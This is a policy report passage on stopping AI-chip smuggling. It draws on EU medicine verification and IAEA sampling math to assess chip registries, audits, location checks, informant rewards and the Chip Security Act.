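More figures are available on errors in the European system. In this table, the figures for the 2019 launch and a year later come from *FMD alerts in 2020*, by an industry consultant, Courtney (2020). Those for July 2019 come from *40% of Manufacturers Fail to Connect to EU Medicines Verification System* (Brennan, 2019), and those for 2023 and 2024 come from the European Commission. The December 2025 figures come from slides by the European Medicines Verification Organisation (EMVO), the non-profit that runs the system (Queirós, *EMVO and EMVS Update*). The sources may not all count alerts in the same way.

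| Date | Alerts as a share of scans | Gaps in participation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | About 6% | |
| July 2019 | About 3% | 40% of makers and 25% of other users not connected |
| Early 2020 | About 1% | |
| January 2023 | About 0.18% (worked back from the 2025 slides) | 3.4% of pharmacies not connected |
| September 2023 | | 26% of packs not marked as used |
| March 2024 | 0.16% to 1.17% in seven countries | 6 of about 116,000 pharmacies and 10.5% of hospitals and similar institutions not connected |
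| December 2025 | 0.08% | 10% of packs not marked as used |

Most early alerts came from clerical errors: some makers had not uploaded their numbers, and some pharmacy scanners turned capital letters into small ones or misread dates. EMVO wanted the alert rate below 0.05% before pharmacists had to refuse every pack that set off an alert. Until then, most countries let pharmacists hand over such packs after a careful check. Six member states still allowed this in March 2024, five years after the launch, so for years an alert often had no consequence.

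Some pharmacists told the Commission's consultants that they had stopped scanning packs out of the database because false alerts held up their work and annoyed patients. This helps explain why about a quarter of packs went unrecorded in September 2023 although almost every pharmacy was connected. In the terms used for chips, enrolment was close to 100% and coverage was about 74%. A chip registry could easily overestimate its coverage in the same way by counting the companies that have signed up. Earlier calculations treated false alarms as extra work for investigators, but in this case false alarms also reduced coverage.

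Mjaanes (2025), EMVO's general manager, puts the number of packs at 10 billion a year. If pharmacists scan nine in ten of them, even the low alert rate of December 2025, 0.08%, produces about 7 million alerts a year. The European Medicines Agency counted 11 confirmed cases of falsification from 2019 to the Commission's 2024 report. That count covers only medicines with EU-wide approval, and one case can involve many packs, but nearly all the alerts must still be false.

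No one knows whether the system reduced falsification. National regulators had not consistently monitored cases before it started, so there is no baseline. Those that answered the consultants' survey all considered their supply chains already safe. Most fakes have turned up outside legal channels, often on websites that never joined the system. The Commission thinks the rules make it harder and more expensive to get fakes into pharmacies, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the numbers. To find out later whether a chip registry worked, its planners would need to run random checks before it starts.

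### How the IAEA samples declared material

Most states without nuclear weapons have agreed to declare their nuclear material to the IAEA and let the agency inspect it. A state reports how much it has, in what form and at which sites. Inspectors divide similar items, such as containers of the same powder, into groups called strata. They count the items to see whether any are missing, then measure a random sample. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* describes the usual test, which compares each measurement with the declared value. A difference above a set threshold counts as an alarm, and inspectors look for its cause.

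Between visits, seals and cameras let inspectors account for the material continuously without measuring it again, which the agency calls continuity of knowledge (*Applications of Nuclear Physics*, 2017). Inspectors give at least 24 hours' notice and visit often enough to detect a theft before anyone could finish a weapon, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023).

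The size of the sample follows from what the agency is afraid of losing. It calls this a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb, and sets it at 8 kg for plutonium. Call the number of items in a stratum N, the number of items a thief would have to falsify to collect a significant quantity d, and the accepted chance of missing the theft β. The detection formula from the probability models puts the chance that a sample of n items misses all d at about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives

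n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) applies the same reasoning to searching satellites for nuclear warheads and describes it as a basis of the IAEA's system. The approximation is good enough in practice, since *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for* found that an exact calculation never lowers the IAEA's sample by more than three items.

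Take a store with 200 containers of 2 kg of plutonium each. A thief needs 8 kg, so d is 4. The agency aims for a detection probability of 90% to 95% for the most sensitive material. At 90%, β is 0.1 and

n ≈ 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)) ≈ 88

At 95% the answer is 106 containers. The exact calculation for 90% gives 87, so inspectors have to measure almost half of the store, whereas about 1,150 checks were enough for a million chips. Inspectors have to check a much larger share because four containers are enough for a bomb, while the smugglers in the example took 2,000 chips.

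The thief could instead take 200 g from each of 40 containers. Then d is 40 and a sample of 12 is enough, but each container is only 10% short. The instruments that inspectors use on intact containers have an uncertainty of 1% to 10%, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, so they could miss the loss. Laboratory analysis of a small amount of the material reduces the uncertainty to between 0.1% and 1%. The agency covers both kinds of theft by making quick, rough measurements of many containers and precise ones of a few.

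The value of d is an assumption and can be wrong. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines the agency's simplification that all items in a stratum have the same mass. If a few of the 200 containers held 4 kg, a thief would need only two of them, and 88 checks would catch the theft 69% of the time instead of 90%. Chips also vary in performance. Officials worried about losing 10,000 H100-equivalents from a million chips might plan about 230 checks. A smuggler who takes only B200s, at about 2.5 H100s each, needs 4,000 chips, and catching that theft with the same probability takes about 576 checks.

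An advisory group gave the IAEA numerical estimates for these goals in 1977. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* lists four numbers: the significant quantity, the time allowed for detection, the detection probability and the false-alarm probability. Chip policy has no agreed equivalent of the significant quantity, on which the other three depend.

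### Material that nobody declares

If a state keeps a second store that it never declared, measuring all 200 containers in the first won't reveal it, because they will all match the records. Iraq, for example, ran a secret weapons programme while the agency was inspecting its declared material. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991.

The agency responded with a second agreement, the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it report more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit more places. Inspectors also take environmental samples on or near a site. Laboratories test them for traces of uranium, plutonium and reactor by-products, which can reveal work the state did not declare.

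The IAEA also limits its annual findings to what it could check. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* gives the results for 137 states. For 75 of them, the agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For 61, it concluded this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material. Another 31 states, which had a basic agreement without the protocol, also got the narrower finding. The agency drew no conclusion about three states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty that had no basic agreement in force. By this standard, a chip registry that passed every random inspection would get only the narrower finding.

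### Which parts apply to chips

Chips should be easier to register at the source than either medicines or nuclear equipment, because fewer companies are involved. Each type of civilian good that nuclear export controls cover has between 6 and 59 makers worldwide, while many steps of the AI supply chain have only one to three companies (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). The European medicines database depends on uploads from more than 1,800 companies, and two-fifths of makers were late.

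Checks are easier to justify for AI chips because each chip is worth more. A busy pharmacist may skip a scan that takes a few seconds on a cheap box of tablets, but a $100 check would add only 0.2% to the price of a chip that costs about $50,000. Tracking chips also takes less record-keeping, since there are tens of millions in the world, compared with 10 billion packs of medicine a year in Europe.

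Seals might also work for AI chips. A US supercomputing centre replaced 0.45% of its chips a year. At that rate, technicians would have to open about 3.5% of eight-chip servers each year to swap a chip, plus some for other repairs. An agency could probably reseal that many. The seal would have to attach the server to its rack or building, since otherwise somebody could move the whole server with the seal intact.

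Other parts of the European medicine system don't transfer well to chips. It can rely on the last person in the chain to scan honestly because pharmacists have no interest in selling fakes and patients don't want them, but the buyer of a smuggled chip wants it to stay hidden. The medicine database is also meant to stop fakes from entering the supply chain, while a chip registry is meant to stop genuine goods from leaving it.

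Chips also emit no radiation, so inspectors have no equivalent of an environmental sample. The closest signals are heat and electricity use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre and that power use can give a rough estimate of its computing capacity. But inspectors can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling by power use alone, and Ansari found no published study of how often this method would raise false alarms. A few hundred smuggled chips in an ordinary building would be very hard to find from heat or power use.

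Resale is another difference. Patients don't usually resell their medicine, and nuclear material mostly stays at a small number of known sites, but a chip can have several owners over a working life of years. If records are right 98.5% of the time at each sale, as in the US medicine survey, and errors are independent, about 6% of chips would have at least one wrong entry after four sales. If a million chips were each sold four times, about 59,000 would have inconsistent records, nearly all because of innocent mistakes.

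Finally, people can use a chip without moving it. Nobody can make a bomb from plutonium that stays in its sealed container, so an intact seal gives the IAEA good evidence that the material is not in a weapon. An intact seal on a server doesn't show who is using the chips inside, because a company in China can rent them remotely. The closest existing record of chip use is cloud companies' billing data, which shows the type of chip and the hours each customer rented. According to Ansari, each company's data covers only its own customers and leaves out chips that owners run for themselves.

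## Proposed registries, audits and location checks

Most proposals for tracking AI chips start with a registry, because inspectors need a list of chips to draw a random sample. Medicine makers and pharmacies took years to fill their lists, even though few of them had any reason to cheat. A chip registry would also have to deal with owners who do have a reason. The proposals differ mainly in how they would get those owners to report honestly, or expose them when they don't.

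### A registry, with an owner responsible for each chip

The registry that Schneider, Fist and Heim proposed in 2023 would record every reported sale, which would help officials trace a chip found in the wrong place. Suppose a server maker sells 2,000 chips to a Malaysian reseller, which sells 1,500 to a cloud company and 500 to a university. If one of the chips turns up in Shanghai, BIS could use the registry to identify its last reported owner.

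BIS could move towards a registry by adding serial numbers to the monthly reports it already requires, which should be cheap. But those reports cover only US-headquartered buyers, so they would not include the shell companies and foreign cloud fronts in CNAS's model.

A reseller who supplies smugglers won't report the sale. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes holding the last recorded owner responsible for a missing chip, so anyone who sold a chip off the record would remain liable for it.

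Suppose a reseller has 200 chips worth $10 million, and a smuggler offers $13 million, a typical markup in CNAS's cases, if the sale stays secret. If auditors have a one-in-five chance of asking to see those chips, and the fine is twice their value, the reseller can expect to gain $2.4 million and lose $4 million, so it should refuse. If the chance is one in ten, it can expect to gain $2.7 million and lose $2 million, so the deal is worth the risk. The liability rule therefore needs frequent audits to deter such sales.

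The rule also works only if the owner has something to lose, since a shell company that buys 200 chips and dissolves a month later will never pay the fine. It should work well on established distributors and cloud companies, but someone has to check who other buyers are before the sale.

### Certified distributors and approved carriers

Harithas would focus controls on the sale and shipping of chips. The US government would certify chip distributors, and a preapproved logistics company, assigned at the point of sale, would carry the chips. Digital waybills would make shipping papers harder to forge. The carrier would tell BIS about any shipment not received within a set time, and BIS would then spot-check the companies involved. Harithas also recommends better software for spotting smuggling tactics, and regional units of BIS staff and officers on loan from local customs authorities.

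The delivery deadline may be the most useful part of the proposal. If a carrier has ten days to deliver 250 servers to Johor and they don't arrive, BIS finds out on the eleventh day. Under the present system, one analyst interviewed by the Commerce Department's auditors was looking for transactions already 12 months old.

Approved carriers would do less to stop a buyer who accepts a delivery and then ships the goods elsewhere. Prosecutors allege that the intermediary in the Supermicro case did this, and an approved carrier would have recorded those deliveries to the intermediary as successful. A rule that also covered onward shipments would help only if the intermediary obeyed it or local customs officers enforced it.

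Certification also has to cover nearly every seller, because smugglers need only one uncertified reseller with enough stock. Certification wouldn't cover most chips that companies already own, including the 400,000 sold before tracking began in the running example, unless their owners also had to sell through certified distributors.

### Private auditors

Grunewald and Aarne propose that importers of certain goods, including AI chips, hire a private audit firm. BIS would accredit the firms, approve their audit plans and penalise firms that failed to carry them out. Accounting firms, testing companies such as SGS and TÜV, chip makers and new specialist companies could apply for accreditation. Auditors would report signs of a violation to BIS.

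They put the cost at about $2.5 million a year for every million chips, or 0.005% of the purchase price. At their rate of 70 inspections a month, that is about $3,000 a visit, which looks low for a trip abroad that may include switching on servers. A realistic mix of large and small sites could need 2,200 visits a year. If each visit cost $30,000, the total would be $66 million a year, still only 0.13% of the chips' $50 billion price.

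Grunewald and Aarne estimate, with high uncertainty, that three BIS staff could set up the programme in two to five months and that running it would take six to 14 staff. Importers would pay for the programme, so it would grow with the number of chips sold, unlike BIS's own inspections.

BIS could make an audit a condition of a licence, or waive the licence for buyers who hire an auditor. Both options became more useful when BIS extended its licence requirements in November 2026, although a licence condition would not apply to the US-headquartered companies that the rule exempts. Grunewald and Aarne also note that BIS has run a similar scheme, the Validated End-User programme, in which it vets companies and coordinates site visits. According to Holland & Knight, the November rule abolished the programme's data-centre authorisation.

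The company under inspection chooses and pays its auditor, which is a weakness. An auditor who reports problems may lose the customer, and prosecutors allege that the conspirators in the Supermicro case arranged for a "friendly" one. A chip maker auditing its own customers would have a similar conflict. BIS could assign auditors itself and bill the importer. It could also repeat 5% of the 840 yearly inspections, which would take 42 trips, about a third of what one export control officer now makes in a year. If an auditor had wrongly passed ten sites, BIS would then have a 40% chance of revisiting at least one of them.

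### The 2026 list of checks

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's 2026 guide, by Avellar and Grunewald, covers checks that officials could introduce within about a year. BIS, the exporter or an accredited auditor could carry out any of them.

| Check | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Site visit | Whether the chips are where they should be | Takes a lot of staff time and money |
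| Video inspection | The same, at lower cost | The owner can stage the scene or use AI to fake the footage |
| Timed replies from the chip | How far away the chip could be | Shows little while chips are in transit or storage |
| Ownership search on the buyer | Whether a restricted company is behind the buyer | Works before the sale, not as continuing monitoring |
| Comparison of the declared use with public business records | Whether the purchase fits the buyer's business | A real cloud company used as a front would pass |

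If an auditor directs a video inspection, the owner can't choose which racks to film. But someone producing fake footage could also follow the auditor's directions. Having a few chips sign a new random number during the call would make the inspection more reliable.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check can be valuable even if smugglers can evade it, because evasion costs them money. At a list price of $50,000 and CNAS's typical markup, a smuggler makes about $15,000 a chip. A check that costs $2,000 a chip to evade therefore won't stop the trade, although it may drive out the smallest dealers. A check that can be evaded only by extracting a key from every chip in a laboratory might stop it.

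One proposal is to check timed replies first, then follow up with a video or site visit only when something looks wrong. This saves money, but a smuggler who passes the timing check would never be visited.

Inspectors could therefore reserve some visits for sites with no sign of trouble. If the million chips are spread over 500 sites and auditors visit 100 of those at random each year, every site has a 20% chance of a visit. That is above the 13% chance at which smuggling becomes unprofitable under the maximum fine, assuming the visit exposes the missing chips and the authorities collect the fine.

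### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require some of these checks. Eastland reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the act, summed up its aim in December 2026 as "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The known drafts would require less than that.

The most detailed one is by Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman and co-sponsor of the act, offered this text in June for the House version of the annual defence bill. It would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced data-centre chips exported to, re-exported to or transferred within a foreign country. Any of these could qualify:

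- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company that keeps continuous control of them, or from another company that Commerce considers reliable
- timed replies to a trusted landmark server
- another method that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip to a forbidden destination

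Two of the four proposals need no tag beyond the serial number. The statements could save a large American cloud company a lot of trouble, and they are harder to abuse than they seem. Supermicro sold its servers and did not operate them, so it couldn't have vouched for them in this way. The risk is that Commerce accepts statements from foreign companies too easily, since the owner of a front company posing as a cloud provider would readily sign one.

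Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies, such as requiring timed replies in Malaysia and accepting statements from American companies in Japan. Smugglers who can move easily will go where the checks are weakest.

The draft doesn't apply to chips inside the United States, where the smugglers in the Justice Department's Operation Gatekeeper allegedly relabelled theirs. If smugglers export such chips under a false description, nobody will fit them with a location mechanism. The rule covers chips already abroad only when someone transfers or re-exports them, which a smuggler won't report. The draft also doesn't tell Commerce to require a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the chip, so any timing check would have to use software or firmware on existing hardware.

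Commerce could also keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply the information. This would amount to a chip registry, but it is optional under the text, which uses the word "may". Until the department creates one, inspectors would have no complete list to sample from at random.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the record should be mandatory, partly because a future treaty might need it. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also compares the March 2026 committee version with the May 2025 original. The table also includes Huizenga's June text.

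| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first mechanisms | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports to BIS when a mechanism can't rule out diversion | Required, within 180 days | Required, within one year | Commerce may require them |
| First study of stronger mechanisms | After one year | After two years | After two years |
| Use of the stronger mechanisms | Required | Commerce may require it | Commerce may require it |

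If the act became law at the end of 2026 with the deadlines in the June text, the first mechanisms would be due by the end of 2027, and the stronger ones might not arrive until about the end of 2030. Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. There are also practical reasons for a longer deadline, since the June text requires a study, a proposed rule and public comment before the final rule.

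Rehman also objects that the audits are only "periodic", which could let owners prepare for them. Periodic audits could still be surprise visits, and Commerce could require random selection and short notice in its final rule. The alleged replicas in the Supermicro case suggest that this option may work only if the audits are a surprise.

The change to reporting may matter more. If a chip stops responding and nobody has to tell BIS, officials can't use that as evidence. But if 1,000 of a million chips were still unresponsive each month after their owners had time to reconnect them, and each compulsory report took an official two hours, the reports would occupy about 12 people full time, unless owners could group them by site.

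The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees to carry out the March version of the bill, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would write the rules, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The full cost of tracking would be higher, because the office does not count conditions for getting an export licence as a cost imposed on companies. It does count the cost of supplying information on request, but it expects companies to have that information already and puts the cost below $214 million a year, the threshold for a major burden.

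### Where the act stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, linked it to the Supermicro charges earlier that month.

The bill then moved into the annual defence bill. A package of Senate amendments would include it alongside two other chip bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), published by Senator Jim Banks's office in July. The House-passed version lacked comparable provisions, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. In November the Trump administration had discussed the three bills with lawmakers but hadn't endorsed them, according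 to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve adding the three bills to the final defence bill. Eastland's sources said the bills had changed very little in the negotiations. As of 4 December, Congress had not published or voted on the final text. The Chip Security Act was likely to become law, but its details could still differ from the June version.

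### Feasibility, lost sales and backdoors

The Semiconductor Industry Association's objection that tracking may not be feasible applies mainly to timed replies. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the act would also accept inspections and company statements, and companies have long known how to do both. Supporters can therefore argue that the act doesn't require an unproven technique. But the easiest options rely most on the owner's honesty, so this defense of the bill depends partly on accepting weaker checks.

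Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an article by a former congressman, argues against the bill on economic grounds. In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, to protect American technology from China. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and he expects new chip rules to send buyers to Chinese suppliers in the same way. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

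The satellite example is a reasonable warning about rules that make every sale harder. But Huawei's figures are for China, where American chips were already hard to buy legally. They are weak evidence of what buyers in places such as Malaysia and Brazil, whom the act would affect, would do if their American chips had to confirm their location. Huizenga's text also requires a yearly assessment of foreign competition, and Commerce could waive the requirements if they put too great a burden on American companies and harmed national security. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and figures to justify the waiver.

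Supporters think tracking could increase sales. The original bill, *Chip Security Act* (2025), published by Representative Huizenga's office, said that better detection of smuggling could allow looser export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. The June text would have Commerce recommend which controls to relax for chips that carry a mechanism. Three location-technology companies made a similar argument in a letter to Congress and acknowledged that they would profit from the law. This account comes from *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an NBC report.

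The benefit to an honest buyer depends on whether the government loosens its licensing rules in return. A Malaysian cloud company that had to wait three months for a licence might accept daily location checks if they cut the wait to two weeks. If Commerce adds the checks but leaves the licensing rules unchanged, the company only gets extra work. The June draft requires recommendations about looser controls, but doesn't require anyone to adopt them.

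Monitoring software can also create a security problem. If lawful customers left the software exposed, a hostile government could find their chips the same way Lava found the ones in China Telecom's network. The June draft would require Commerce to study new vulnerabilities and to prioritize reducing confidentiality and security risks when it designs the stronger mechanisms. That seems sensible on paper, but its value will depend on who tests the software.

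China objects to the proposals over control as well as security. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20 and cited American proposals to track chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A year later Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

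The June draft says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. But the wording leaves the department's other export powers untouched, so a buyer who distrusts Washington may not find it very reassuring. Letting customers inspect the monitoring code, as Nvidia does with Fleet Intelligence, would probably reassure them more, because they can check what it does.

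Location checks and registries raise different privacy concerns. A timed reply shows only that a chip is within a certain distance of a server, and officials could ask only whether the chip is in a given country. A registry shows how many chips each company has and where they are, which would be useful to competitors and foreign spies. The June draft calls for Commerce to explain how its rules would work in countries that restrict the export of data. BIS could reduce the risk by leaving most records with the companies and requesting them only for the chips it selects, much as American drug companies keep their own sales records. A company could then alter its records before answering, unless it had to give BIS a sealed copy in advance.

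### Rewards for informants

Rewards for informants could expose smuggling that never appears in a registry. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people 10% to 30% of the fines collected when their original information leads to a successful enforcement case. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the Senate had passed the bill by late May 2026, but it still needed a House vote. Tom Kean, a Republican, and Julie Johnson, a Democrat, had introduced a House version the previous December (Edwards 2025, *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Strengthen AI Chip Export Control Enforcement*).

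The Senate's bill would give BIS 120 days to open a secure website for reports. BIS would have to begin a formal investigation of a credible report within 60 days and update the informant every 30 days. The bill would provide confidentiality and forbid employers to punish people who lawfully report violations. Fines would go into a special fund that pays the rewards.

Rewards for informants should work well against staged inspections, because staging takes many people. Suppose 20 warehouse workers know that the servers on show are replicas, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it for a reward. The chance that at least one does is 64%, even if the inspector notices nothing. A logistics firm's representative supplied the crucial evidence in Operation Gatekeeper, though the public account doesn't mention a reward.

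For the $120 million order that CNAS cited, the maximum fine of twice the value would be $240 million, and an informant could receive $24 million to $72 million. But the informant gets a share only of what BIS collects. If the buyer was a shell company with no money, a warehouse worker who took a serious risk might get nothing. Rewards would therefore attract more tips about established companies than about the short-lived ones that CNAS described. A fixed minimum payment from the fund would help, but would also bring in more doubtful tips.

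It would also be hard for the United States to protect a worker in Malaysia or Thailand from retaliation by an employer there. Tips also take time to handle. If BIS had 500 open investigations from informants, the 30-day updates alone would come to about 6,000 a year. BIS's ordinary cases take four to five years, so it would need more investigators for the 60-day limit to make much difference.

### What works with a sample

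Some proposals work when officials check only a small share of chips, while others fail as soon as smugglers find a gap.

| Proposal | Is a sample enough? | Who or what still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | No, it must list nearly every chip | Owners who never report |
| Liability for the last recorded owner | Yes for the audits, no for the ownership records | Companies with no assets |
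| Certified distributors and approved carriers | No, nearly every seller must take part | Buyers who divert chips after delivery |
| Private auditors | Yes, if they have a full list of sites | Secret sites and convincing replicas |
| Timed replies | In practice, no | Chips that never send a first reply |
| Checks on buyers | No, they must cover every sale | New companies with clean records |
| Rewards | Yes, and they need no list | Networks in which nobody talks |

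Location checks that time chips' replies could in theory work with a random sample of chips. But the owner has to install software on the chips that reply, so a smuggler would know which ones to leave in place. Installing the software on every chip avoids this problem and costs little once the system exists.

Approved carriers and timed replies would work well together. A carrier could confirm delivery within ten days, and the buyer could have another 30 days to switch the servers on and get signed replies from the chips. The intermediary in the Supermicro case bought servers for about two years, so under this rule the first missed deadline could have stopped later orders. Some honest buyers would miss the deadline because their buildings weren't ready. They could ask for more time and, in exchange, accept an early visit from an inspector, who would switch on a few servers in the warehouse.

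Random audits and liability also complement each other, because an audit identifies a missing chip and the liability rule determines who pays for it. Rewards for workers who report diversion cover part of what auditors can't see, such as replicas and undeclared sites. A company that wanted to divert chips would have to deceive the auditor and trust every worker who knew to stay silent.

The main obstacle to such a combination is getting nearly every seller and owner to take part, rather than cost. Timed replies might cost up to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers, and audits of a million chips between $2.5 million and $66 million. Together that is less than 0.2% of what the chips cost, although a registry would add some paperwork and several more BIS staff. American law can require exporters and their customers to take part, through licences and the threat of losing future supplies,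 but it has little power over a government that already has tens of thousands of undeclared chips. Rewards are the only proposal here that doesn't depend on the owner's cooperation, and Rahman expects them to work much less well against governments than against companies.
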